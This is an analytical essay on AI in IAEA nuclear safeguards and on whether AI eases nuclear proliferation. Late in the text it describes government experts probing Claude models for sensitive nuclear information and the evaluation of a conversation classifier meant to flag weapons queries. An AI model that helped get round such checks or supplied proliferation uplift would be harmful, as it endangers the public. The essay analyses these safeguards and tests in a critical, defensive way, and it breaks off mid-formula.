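The tool works well partly because of how it is trained. Ready-made vision models have been trained on few pictures of casks, and nuclear sites differ so much that a model trained at one may do badly at another. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate model for each camera and area of interest. They take a large vision model that already recognises general features and add a small classifier for a single yes-or-no question. The software selects the pictures it would learn most from, the inspector labels them, and the software copies each label to similar pictures. The team, which includes IAEA staff, tested the tool at both inspectorates, and the IAEA plans to build it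 into its own review program.

*FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a toolkit that finds pictures matching a reviewer's typed description. The researchers processed images from a training exercise overnight and showed the results to the participants on the last day. The participants liked it, which is encouraging but doesn't show how often the matches were right.

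In *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, Schiff and Ashtakala see gaps in taking the IAEA's new tools beyond pilot programmes. This is now slightly too harsh for video, since seven authorised facilities are more than a pilot, though they are still a small part of the system.

### Rare events and false alarms

At the IAEA's October 2021 meeting on AI, a working group on safeguards looked at video surveillance and spent fuel verification, and found similar problems with accuracy and false alarms in both. Sokolov (2021) concluded in an IAEA presentation, *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*, that AI would not replace inspectors but could become "a smart aid". For video, the group wanted developers to penalise false negatives, which are real events the software misses.

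An invented example shows why both kinds of error matter. Suppose a site has 20 cameras and each takes a picture every ten minutes. In a year they take about a million pictures. Suppose 40 of these show a cask on the move. The share of alarms that are real is then:

share real = (recall × 40) / (recall × 40 + false-alarm rate × 999,960)

The developers can choose among three settings:

| Setting | False-alarm rate | Real pictures flagged | Real pictures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
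|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1% | 39 | 1 | about 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 0.1% | 38 | 2 | about 1,000 | 3.7% |
| Strict | 0.01% | 32 | 8 | about 100 | 24% |

At the middle setting, the software classifies 99.9 per cent of the empty pictures correctly, yet about 26 of every 27 alarms are false. The rare faults in control rod drives present much the same problem. Even so, the inspector has to look at only about 1,040 pictures instead of a million.

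Penalising false negatives means giving each miss a weight, w, and choosing the setting with the lowest total cost:

cost = w × missed pictures + false alarms

If a miss counts the same as a false alarm, the strict setting is best by a wide margin. The middle setting becomes best once a miss counts more than 150 times as much, and the sensitive setting once it counts more than 9,000 times as much. Someone has to choose this weight, w, before any inspector opens the footage, and that choice is a judgement about safeguards.

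Real footage is easier for the software than this in one way, because a cask takes time to move and so appears in several pictures, and the software needs to catch only one of them. But it may miss all of them for the same reason, such as a crane blocking the view for the whole move.

Even a correct alarm in this example means only that a cask has moved, which is nearly always legitimate. The inspector still has to compare the movement with the operator's declaration. Actual diversion would be so much rarer that no inspectorate could use ordinary footage to measure how well its software detects diversion.

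The weak point in the IAEA's position is the footage that the software discards. If it reduces 700 events to 11, a person reviews only those 11, and no one checks whether the other 689 were relevant. The inspector still draws the conclusion but has less control over the evidence for it. During a trial, inspectors can review all the footage with and without the software and count what it missed, and the Joint Research Centre did test its models at length with inspectors. In routine use, inspectors could also check a random sample of discarded clips. If they found nothing relevant in 300 clips, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the discarded clips contained anything relevant. That would be some reassurance, though 1 per cent of a large archive is still a lot of footage.

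### Spent fuel

Spent fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors need to know that all the fuel in a pond is there. A fuel assembly is a bundle of thin rods, or pins, and somebody could in principle remove a few. The IAEA calls this a partial defect, and counting assemblies would not reveal it.

One way to look inside an assembly is passive gamma emission tomography, which resembles a medical scan. Detectors around the assembly count the gamma rays that the fuel gives off in different directions. A computer then works backwards to a cross-section in which each pin should appear as a spot. In simplified form it solves

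y ≈ Ax

where y is the list of detector counts, x the unknown activity at each point in the cross-section, and A a table of how strongly each point should register at each detector. The difficulty is that fuel absorbs gamma rays, so the outer pins partly hide the inner ones. The measurements also contain noise, and several different cross-sections may fit them about equally well.

*Quantitative Imaging and Automated Fuel Pin Identification for Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) combines better image reconstruction with machine learning that identifies missing pins automatically. It also estimates how active each pin is. The aim was to reduce the user's work and make the results faster and more reliable. An inspector can compare the resulting map with the declared contents of the assembly.

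In 2021 the working group found AI's accuracy in spent-fuel verification "sometimes on a par with traditional instruments", but too low for autonomous decisions. It liked that computer simulations can supply plenty of training and test data for the task, and that specialists can check the software's reasoning against physics. But if the same simulator produces both sets of data, a mistake in it will spoil both, and the test will not show it.

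The IAEA already uses tomography under an inspector's supervision. As of its August 2025 report, the agency was still finishing a version that can run unattended, and the remaining work included making the software reliable in all expected circumstances.

Inspectors can also check spent fuel by the blue glow around it in water, called Cherenkov light, which comes from charged particles travelling faster than light does in water. The strength and pattern of the glow help an inspector tell spent fuel from something else, or notice that pins are missing. The IAEA has authorised a partly autonomous robot, the Robotized Cherenkov Viewing Device, for this viewing, including checks for partial defects. The IAEA says the robot improves accuracy and reduces staff's exposure to radiation, because they need to spend less time at the pond. Australia's support programme has supplied computer vision software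 that helps the robot operate by itself. This is a modest use of AI, and it is beneficial even if a person judges every picture.

### Satellite images

Analysts in Vienna use satellite images to check that a site looks the way the state described it, to plan inspections and to search for construction that nobody declared. The basic technique is change detection. Software lines up two pictures of the same place from different dates, compares them point by point, and flags the points where

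|brightness at date 2 − brightness at date 1| > threshold

An analyst then works out what changed and compares it with the state's declaration. A longer shadow or a snowfall can also cross the threshold, so developers want models that recognise whole objects such as buildings. Satellites can show activity as well as construction. According to Parada and colleagues, analysts can use vapour from cooling towers or hot discharges into nearby water to help estimate how much a facility is running.

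*Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* reports a test of a model on images of nuclear facilities from various sources. The model identified most of the target structures, with some false positives. The paper predicts that the model will substantially reduce analysts' work. That is likely for mapping known sites, but searching a whole country for an unknown site would involve far more empty land, and therefore many more chances of a false alarm.

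Training data are scarce here too. Commercial satellites take plenty of pictures, but few show undeclared nuclear work, and experts have to label each one carefully before a model can learn from it. Some laboratories make up for the shortage with computer-generated pictures. For this reason, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States introduced a collection of real and artificial pictures of uranium hexafluoride containers in 2023, according to the Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety, security and safeguards*. Uranium hexafluoride is the form in which uranium enters an enrichment plant. *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards* describes improving the pictures in rounds, after experiments that tested the data. Participants at the 2025 workshop suggested that the IAEA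 try artificial data but check whether the resulting models work on real scenes. They also recommended that it develop its own benchmarks for satellite analysis.

### Searching open sources

Scientific papers, news, trade records and social media can reveal nuclear work that a state has not declared. A university might publish research on a process that does not appear in the country's reports to the IAEA. The agency's Open-Source Information System continuously collects material from the web. Analysts review it, tag it and add what is relevant to a library for the State Evaluation Groups.

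Analysts find much of this material with search terms, so they can miss papers that use different words. The IAEA has built prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by fuel-cycle stage. It reported progress in 2025 with machine learning for collecting and processing information, and said that new tools for setting priorities had made analysts more efficient and effective, but it did not say by how much.

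Large language models could go further by answering an analyst's question from the library. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation. Software turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents its meaning, and does the same with the question. It then compares the two:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the vector for the question and d is the vector for a passage. The closer the result is to 1, the more similar their meanings. The software puts the most similar passages into the model's prompt, and the model uses them to write an answer with references that the analyst can check. Updating the library is also much cheaper than retraining the model.

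But a good answer depends on the right passage, which the search may miss. Parada and colleagues therefore say only that the method can "at least partially" reduce the problem of wrong answers. Participants in the 2025 workshop described a related difficulty as "Knowing When You Don't Know". If an analyst asks whether a country has published anything on a certain process, and the search misses the one relevant paper, the system can truthfully report only that it found nothing. The analyst could easily take this to mean that the country has published nothing on the process.

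The department has also introduced a chatbot that runs offline on the IAEA's own computers, so confidential data stay in the building. The IAEA describes it as a tool for administrative support. Another system reads paper declarations so staff don't have to type them in. These ordinary office uses of AI are probably the least controversial.

### Advice from the 2025 workshop

The workshop summary in STR-406 is cautious about large language models. It describes hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers, as "currently an inevitable feature of generative AI", and advises the department to find ways to detect them. One suggestion is to use knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things, such as a company, the equipment it makes and the laboratory that bought it. A model that draws on such a graph is less likely to invent a connection.

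The participants accepted that nobody may be able to explain fully how a model reached a result. They asked instead for rigorous validation, so that the IAEA would trust a system because of its record in tests. This is a sensible standard for finding casks, since inspectors have plenty of cask movements to test a system on. It is harder to apply to the search for secret facilities, because so few cases are known.

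The workshop also favoured smaller models built for a single job. They cost less to run, suit an organisation with limited computing resources and strict security, are easier to understand, and in some cases perform better. The results from video review support this advice, since the European tool relies on a small classifier for each camera. The case is less clear for reading and comparing documents. Large models have improved a great deal since January 2025, and STR-406's statement that AI "does not reason" already looks dated. The department could test both kinds on its own documents, which is roughly what the workshop meant by trying things on a small scale first.

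The participants also thought that larger, multimodal models, which handle pictures and text together, might spot unexpected movements in surveillance footage with very few labelled examples. This would help because a model trained to recognise casks may miss somebody who removes material in another container. They were warier of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and could expose the department to manipulated data and unauthorised access. They also noted that AI may have uses in enrichment and reprocessing.

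The IAEA describes human control as staff checking the output, keeping records and continuing to test a system for as long as they use it. The department's existing procedures help because committees from different parts of the department review the evaluation of each state, and special teams re-examine a selection of the evaluations every year. If one analyst trusted the software too much and made an error, several colleagues would have a chance to catch it, but they might miss it if they all relied on the same filtered evidence.

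### Forged images, biased data and trust

Generative AI makes false evidence easier to produce. Parada and colleagues point out that a state could forge a satellite picture to hide its own work or to incriminate a rival. The idea is older than AI. They cite a Swedish agency that hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by covering the buildings with trees and fields.

The IAEA's best protection against forged satellite images is probably that its analysts can choose images directly from a company's catalogue and use several kinds of satellite, including radar satellites. A forger would have to deceive several suppliers consistently. Images and documents from other governments are riskier. Some investigations of undeclared activity began with such information, and Article VIII of the Statute encourages members to provide it. The IAEA assesses it before use, with methods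 that range from using its own safeguards data to what former Director General Mohamed ElBaradei called "google searches and common sense". Workshop participants suggested that specially trained AI models, fact-checking tools and staff who know what AI can fake could help. In serious cases, the IAEA would still want to send an inspector, if the state allowed it.

Biased training data could do harm even if nobody forges anything. If developers train a relevance filter on documents that analysts marked as important, and those analysts spent most of their time on a few countries, the filter may learn to flag documents about those countries and miss similar signs elsewhere. The few cases of secret nuclear work that the IAEA knows about are also a poor sample, because they leave out any that went undiscovered. The IAEA insists that it treats states differently only on technical and legal grounds,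 such as their nuclear capabilities and the type of agreement they have. A filter biased against certain countries would undermine that claim.

The IAEA responds by asking for representative data, quality checks and human validation. These measures are right but not sufficient, because an analyst who sees only the documents the filter selected will have trouble noticing what it left out. Adding some randomly chosen documents to the analyst's feed would help, though reviewing them would take extra time.

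States may also distrust conclusions they cannot check. The use of AI matters less when the IAEA suspects a violation, because the agency can go back to the photograph or document, collect samples and ask the state for an explanation, without mentioning that software noticed the problem first. The 2021 working group also thought that the software's results could be explained, since methods exist for visualising which parts of a picture influenced them.

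A finding of no indication of diversion is more difficult, because other states rely on it and part of the evidence may now be footage that nobody watched. The workshop's answer was transparency and accountability. The IAEA can't be completely open, because a detailed description of what the software looks for would help a state evade detection, but it could publish the software's miss rates for different types of facility without revealing much.

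Two American laboratories have tried to work out in advance what states might accept. *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards* describes a workshop where experts considered an imaginary AI system that identifies signs of diversion and misuse. They discussed who should govern it and which uses would be unethical. The imaginary system is much closer to recommending a conclusion than anything the IAEA has described using. It could rank states by suspicion and leave the final decision to a person, which would satisfy the wording of STR-406 but perhaps not its purpose.

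### The symposium of November 2026

The IAEA held a safeguards symposium in Vienna from 9 to 12 November 2026, its first since 2022. The IAEA's *Scientific Programme* lists AI under all three main themes. The organisers invited work on deploying AI and on managing AI tools throughout their working lives, and also listed AI among the technologies that could undermine safeguards.

About 1,000 people attended. In Xinhua's account of the opening, Massimo Aparo, head of the Department of Safeguards, mentioned closer work with industry, training for states and better equipment for inspectors, but did not mention any results from AI. The European figure from May is still the clearest public measure of how much work AI saves in safeguards.

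Managing the tools may be a large job. A model for one camera can fail when a technician moves the camera, the operator changes the lighting or a new type of cask arrives. Inspectors then have to label new pictures and test the model again. If the IAEA extended the method to all of its nearly 1,400 cameras, it would have at least that many models to maintain, and keeping them reliable would take up some of the time saved on reviewing footage.

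## Could AI make nuclear weapons easier to acquire?

STR-406, the workshop summary that describes how AI can help inspectors, also briefly discusses how AI might help a state evade them. The IAEA writes that AI "may be used in nuclear material production", including the sensitive stages of enrichment and reprocessing, and that policymakers and industries will have to work together to prevent misuse. It adds that AI may change "the proliferation landscape", and that the Department of Safeguards must stay informed about anything that could undermine safeguards.

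In STR-406, the IAEA cautiously acknowledges this possibility without assessing it. It does not estimate how much AI would help a state that wanted a bomb, or name the industries it has in mind. Its statement would also cover a commercial enrichment company that used AI to run its plant more cheaply, because enrichment is a sensitive stage. The statement appears in a list of "actionable ideas" but gives the IAEA itself nothing to do, and a disclaimer makes the workshop's participants responsible for the views.

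The International Security Advisory Board, a group of independent experts who advise the US State Department, published a report on AI and arms control in November 2023. The board worried more about other weapons than nuclear ones, warning that AI was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development", according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*. On nuclear weapons, by Nextgov's account, the board wrote mostly about detection. It hoped AI would detect early signs of a secret programme, including hints that a government had switched from civilian to military aims.

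### The argument that AI lowers the barriers

A nuclear weapons programme needs material and equipment, whose trade governments restrict, and skilled people, who have always been scarce. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) warn that large language models may soon stand in for some of the specialists a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work.

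They then argue that AI companies give general-purpose models some ability in weapons work without intending to. The companies train these models to do mathematics, programming and science as well as possible, because this brings in revenue across many industries. Hardly any customers want software for making bombs, so a company would not develop it for its own sake. This is a good argument, and it means that export controls on specialised nuclear software would not be enough.

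The last step concerns how governments would respond if AI made the necessary skills easier to acquire. A government that gave up on a bomb because the work looked too difficult might reconsider, which would lead to more attempts. Another might try anyway, but with fewer specialists, fewer suspicious purchases abroad and fewer tests that outsiders could notice, which would make its programme harder to detect. If AI only made programmes easier to hide, outsiders might see no change for years, so the absence of newly discovered programmes would be weak evidence against the warning.

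Allison and Herzog offer little direct evidence for the size of either effect. In their worst case, AI systems could "rival entire weapon design teams within just a few years". They think detection has the advantage today, and use a formal model to explore how the contest between concealment and detection might develop.

People disagree about whether a lack of skill has kept anyone from acquiring nuclear weapons, and whether an AI model can pass on the kind of skill that matters. Few dispute that a weapons programme needs skilled people or that AI has some of the relevant skills.

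### Material and the plants that produce it

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) is the most thorough sceptical study. It comes from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a non-governmental research and training centre, and sums up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". Bajema and Zarka argue that AI could make parts of a weapons programme run better, but would not enable countries or groups to acquire nuclear weapons if they previously could not. Their main reason is that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium. A state still needs large plants, money and experienced people for long enough to finish the work.

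The study took a year, and a US Defense Department agency paid for it. Bajema and Zarka interviewed specialists, held a workshop and sent out a survey of about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the core nuclear questions, the majority from the United States and allied countries. Their answers on nuclear weapons were moderate:

| Part of a programme | How the experts expected AI to help | Limits they saw |
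|---|---|---|
| Design, with models built for the task | Most agreed it could help, above all with simulation | Needs good data |
| Design, with generative AI | A modest aid | Less useful for specialised or classified designs |
| Manufacturing, with 3D printing and robots | Small gains in efficiency | Doubtful for the most sensitive parts |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Potentially useful for improving and troubleshooting a process | Complexity and lack of data |

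These are expectations rather than measurements, but most of the experts thought AI would help with some part of acquiring nuclear weapons. Sceptics and alarmists therefore agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

The formula for time saved on a reactor project also applies here. Suppose a country needs ten years to get its first weapon, and the work that AI can speed up takes three of them. If AI does that work five times faster, the country needs:

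10 × (1 − 0.3 + 0.3/5) = 7.6 years

An infinitely fast AI would reduce this only to seven years. If the engineers can do their calculations while builders put up the plant, AI might save no time, though the country might manage with a smaller team, which would help a government that wanted to keep the work secret.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI can also make nuclear material easier to obtain. A model might advise on how to design and run a fuel-cycle plant, and 3D printing might let a country make parts that export controls stop it from buying. Bajema and Zarka partly agree, writing in their appendix that AI together with 3D printing and robotics could shorten timelines, shrink the production site and help a programme avoid detection. This is hard to reconcile with their main text, where they say that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme.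 The main text probably describes the present and the appendix what might happen over the next five to ten years, but they could have made that clearer.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, is less impressed by 3D printing. An enrichment plant full of printed machines gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary machines, and heat probably helped outsiders find a secret North Korean site. Buying special printing materials also leaves a trail, as buying metal tubes did in the past. This holds for any plant large enough to matter. But Montgomery concedes that printing could help hide some steps that already leave less trace.

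AI could help a proliferator most in those later steps. Turning material into a weapon can take place in small or scattered laboratories, as Allison and Herzog note, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on the production of the material. If AI mainly speeds up the work that inspectors can hardly see, others would have less time to intervene, even though the production plants remain as visible as before. The IAEA's conversion times offer some protection against this because they already assume that the state has mastered the weapons work.

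### Hands-on skill and the Khan network

Engineers know many things they have never written down, such as how a machine sounds when it is about to fail. Scholars call this tacit knowledge. Bajema and Zarka consider it a core barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons, because people gain it through years of practice, and a model trained on documents can reproduce only part of it.

Montgomery, a political scientist, makes tacit knowledge part of a more general theory about why technology spreads slowly. He divides the process into four stages:

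- Diffusion, when new users get access to a technology.
- Adoption, when they put it into production or wide use.
- Integration, when they change their existing systems to fit it.
- Stabilisation, when other countries react and try to limit the effects.

A programme can get stuck at any of them. A country may obtain a design but lack the factories it requires, or adopt a new machine and then find that the rest of its programme was set up for the old one. Montgomery uses the term "absorption capacity" for the money, institutions and ability to experiment that a country needs.

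Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan, who stole plans for enrichment machines from Urenco, a European company, and brought them to Pakistan. Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that this slowed proliferation, contrary to the usual account. Urenco had already abandoned the stolen design, the plans contained gaps and mistakes, and nobody had explained why the designers chose particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to pursue the stolen one. Montgomery cites physicist Scott Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simple machines themselves took an average of two. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

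Khan's customers also became easier to trace because they all bought the same parts. American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003, the authorities intercepted a ship whose cargo the agencies had tracked from the factory. Governments then tightened export controls. Montgomery expects similar reactions to AI, and therefore only a small net effect on proliferation.

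The comparison between six years and two is weaker than it looks, because countries that could design their own machines were probably better at engineering from the start and might have been faster with or without help. Montgomery himself observes that the states that seek assistance are often the least able to use it. Libya might have made even less progress without Khan. The case is convincing evidence that plans alone are not enough, but it is less convincing as evidence that they hold a program back.

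North Korea also fits Montgomery's argument poorly. It chose a better design from Khan's network and quickly moved to making the parts itself, probably by 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not materially speed it up. But Montgomery accepts that the enrichment programme has added to the country's stockpile. A determined government with enough engineers could therefore absorb the technology.

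Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that machines for enriching uranium were rare and difficult to use, but commercial AI is everywhere, so most states probably already have people who can use it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the military's drone operations. The comparison is not close, because the hobbyists already had the skill the military needed, while being good with a chatbot does not teach someone to run a precision workshop.

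The plans that A. Q. Khan stole came without the designers' reasons, and a good language model can often explain the reasons behind a technical choice. An engineer who is stuck can describe the problem and get suggestions at once, without recruiting a foreign expert. Some of what counted as tacit knowledge in the 1980s may only have been knowledge that nobody had explained to the buyers, and AI could plausibly supply much of it. AI could not supply the factories or trained manpower that Khan also mentioned.

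Bajema and Zarka's experts also thought that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. This is persuasive for a complete novice, but less so for a competent engineer from a neighbouring field, who can do practical work, can check most of the model's answers and lacks only some specialised knowledge.

### Governments that could build a bomb but have not

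Only nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could make them. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the countries that explored getting them and went no further. Brazil and Argentina went somewhat further before they stopped. Montgomery thinks the lack of a clear motive did a lot to hold these countries back.

Bajema and Zarka, too, argue that the discussion of AI has focused on people's capabilities and neglected their intentions. They also ask what problem a proliferator would need AI to solve. Scientists solved many of the technical problems decades ago, and a government may prefer a proven method to an AI-generated one that it can't easily check.

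Allison and Herzog answer that willingness and opportunity both matter. A government may want a bomb, but not enough to commit 15 years and a large share of its scientists to building one. If AI reduced the time and staff needed, some governments that were almost willing might go ahead. This is possible in principle, but a government that starts a weapons programme also risks sanctions, the loss of allies and military attack, and AI does not make any of these less severe. It might reduce the chance of being caught, which is why the two sides keep returning to detection.

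Judging from past cases, AI could matter most to states that have a working industry, some nuclear engineers and a reason to want a weapon, but too few specialists to be confident of success. Sweden and Japan already had enough engineers, so easier access to expertise would have changed little for them. Libya lacked nearly everything, and expert advice would not have given it the industry it needed.

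Bajema and Zarka's findings fit this middle group. They expect the biggest gains to go to states with expertise and resources, which can build their own models and train them on private or secret data. But they also expect AI to help states new to nuclear weapons more than it helps established nuclear powers, which have already perfected their designs. A newcomer with money and good engineers meets both conditions. It would still need AI specialists to work with nuclear engineers, who Bajema and Zarka warn are rarely in the same teams or institutions as them.

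Such a country could also try to steal weapons data. The basic science of nuclear weapons is public, but design details are secret and so aren't available to train AI models. As the nuclear powers digitise more of their weapons work, Bajema and Zarka expect that work to become more vulnerable to hackers who use AI. A state that stole a good dataset could use AI to interpret it, so the nuclear powers' computer security may matter as much as any limit on what chatbots will discuss.

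### Groups without a state behind them

A terrorist group can't build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy nuclear material. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a later VCDNP report, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) think such a group probably couldn't build a modern nuclear weapon but might manage a crude device using public information. AI adds less when it repeats information that is already public. They conclude that access to material is the main bottleneck, and that the useful question is whether AI could help somebody defeat a nuclear site's security.

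The evidence comes from meetings and consultations in 2025 between nuclear security experts and AI developers. The participants expected AI to help attackers mainly with choosing a target and planning the attack, and less with carrying it out. They worried most about a model's ability to combine large amounts of public information that few people would have the patience or training to read. At the best-protected sites, attackers would probably still need physical access. Some participants doubted that the newest models added much, because older software can also search large collections of documents. The group did not settle how much the newest models would help attackers beyond what other tools already provide.

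The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, organised the meetings with the VCDNP and paid for the series. Its own account, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), similarly concludes that AI is more likely to be an "accelerant" for existing threats than to create new ones, and that the main bottleneck is material, not dangerous knowledge. The Forum therefore suggests that it might be better to concentrate on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites than on the abilities of AI models.

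This conclusion is convenient for AI companies. VCDNP likewise expects the responsibility for reducing the risks to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear security community. The argument may be right, since guarding nuclear material well protects against every attacker, including one who uses a model that no company controls. The Forum also mentions measures developers could take, such as removing certain information from models or using software to flag suspicious requests.

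But calling material the bottleneck does not make help with the other steps harmless. In the simplest case:

chance of success = chance of getting material × chance of making it work

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the nuclear material and, if it succeeds, a 1 in 10 chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 100,000. If AI doubles the second chance, the overall chance doubles to 2 in 100,000. If AI also doubles the chance of theft, it rises to 4 in 100,000. Stealing the material is still by far the harder step, which keeps the risk small, but a better chance of making a device raises the risk in proportion. This is also an argument for spending on security, because halving the chance of theft halves the overall chance.

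Most groups would also have easier ways to do harm. Bajema and Zarka note that conventional weapons are simpler to obtain, use and control, and that violent groups have mostly stayed with methods they know. This is a good reason to expect few attempts, but it applies less to the rare group that wants a nuclear weapon for its own sake.

### Tests by AI developers and government laboratories

Private companies can't easily test whether a model can reveal dangerous information about nuclear weapons, because the experts who could judge its answers aren't allowed to tell the company what they know. The AI company Anthropic therefore began working in April 2024 with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that government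 experts tried to get such information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model.

After a year of this, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that it could share without revealing secrets. Anthropic reported that, in a preliminary test on several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the queries about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

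These three figures show that the test was unlike ordinary use. If the only errors were missed weapons queries, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been weapons queries, whereas Anthropic says nuclear topics of any kind are rare in real conversations. If there were 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among those, the actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 3 per cent, which would mean many false alarms across millions of conversations.

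Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. During a crisis in the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second program, which reviewed flagged conversations together, classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some deliberately dangerous prompts, but the example Anthropic gives involved its own testers, who did not know the classifier was running. This result is good evidence that the classifier works, but it does not show whether anyone was seeking a weapon.

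More importantly, these figures measure only how well a filter recognises a topic. Anthropic's account includes no results on uplift, meaning how much Claude could have helped a weapons programme. The NNSA's experts may know, at least for the models of 2024 and 2025, but any findings may be secret, and outsiders can't tell whether they were reassuring.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise as security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. She is right that a model cannot recite a secret that was not in its training data. But it could still help by explaining public science, finding errors or working out an answer for itself, and a filter on conversations can catch that kind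 of help too.

A dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic threatened the partnership in 2026. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology. If only a government laboratory can judge the answers, a dispute like this can stop the tests.

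Anthropic's published priorities have moved away from nuclear weapons. In March 2025, the company added a threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That threshold would have covered the middle group of countries well. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, lists four priority risks: known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, new kinds of such weapons, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The company says it considers other risks important too.

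The same pattern appears in the system card, a report on pre-release tests, that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. For biological weapons, specialists tried to misuse the model, researchers measured how much it helped people, and automated tests covered individual tasks. The card's summary of catastrophic risk findings has no category for nuclear or radiological weapons, and this omission doesn't show whether the model could help someone acquire them. Anthropic may consider the danger small because the material is hard to get, or it may leave the question to government laboratories.

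One category in the system card comes close to the question about states, covering AI that could dramatically speed up the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached this level, because the company's own AI research had not doubled in speed and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The model's effect on AI research is a sensible general indicator, but it is weak evidence of how much the model would help a nuclear engineer.

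Other companies face the same difficulty in designing tests. The Frontier Model Forum explains that experts in biology and chemistry can identify knowledge that is dangerous in itself, but that in nuclear security such knowledge is harder to separate from the general skill of breaking into a protected site. In January 2026, the Forum still listed nuclear-related AI tests that need no secret information as a possible subject for future work.

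### What better skill at physics would change

Bajema and Zarka were doubtful partly because, they argued, public models often make plausible mistakes that only someone with real expertise can spot. A model that reliably did research calculations in theoretical physics would weaken this objection.

If a model could work out answers that weren't in its training data, Khlaaf's point about that data would be weaker. A government short of theoretical physicists could then use the model to do some of their work.

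Even then, the government might not be much closer to a bomb. Someone who understands the subject would still have to decide what to calculate, which is a large part of the work in a weapons programme, and supply the necessary information. Some answers also depend on measurements that governments keep secret, and a model that lacks those measurements cannot make up for them by calculating well.

Anthropic's system card suggests that AI still struggled with open-ended work in September 2026. In chemical and biological tests, Mythos 5.1 produced weak new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. Those tests did not cover nuclear physics, so they are only a loose guide to AI's abilities in that field. Still, a model that excels at set problems can be much less reliable at running a project.

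Theoretical physics was probably the lowest barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons. Bajema and Zarka describe the science behind them as "rather simple and well documented" in public literature. Better calculations may help a state refine a design or rely less on testing, but it would still need the same material, factories and people who can do precise work.

Bajema and Zarka wrote that AI's role could grow dramatically if models mastered the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology, or if AI could do hands-on work through robots. Better physics calculations would partly meet the first condition but not the second, and a country short of good machinists would gain more from such robots than from more help with theory.

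## Will detection keep pace with concealment?

Even if AI makes part of a secret weapons programme easier, other countries may still discover the programme in time to stop it. Inspectors and intelligence agencies can also use AI to search camera footage, satellite images and trade records. The outcome therefore depends on which side improves faster. Allison and Herzog built a formal model of this race, which is a good place to start because they had to write their assumptions down.

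### Allison and Herzog's model

The model gives each side a score. P(t) is a proliferator's ability to avoid detection t years after 2025, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect a secret programme. The difference is the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

A positive index favours the proliferator. Allison and Herzog start with P(0) = 20 and D(0) = 50, so the index begins at −30. They chose these values to express a common view that detection is well ahead today. The points have no measured units, so nobody could measure a real programme's concealment on this scale. Allison and Herzog call the index a heuristic and say it is not meant to predict anything.

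Concealment improves smoothly along an S-curve, on the reasoning that companies keep improving AI for commercial reasons:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here g is the growth rate, and 120 is a ceiling that represents the limits of physics and material supply. Detection improves in jumps, from 50 to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog compare these jumps to two past advances: swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces to pick up traces of nuclear material, and the routine use of sharp satellite images.

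Another formula turns the index into a chance of catching a secret programme:
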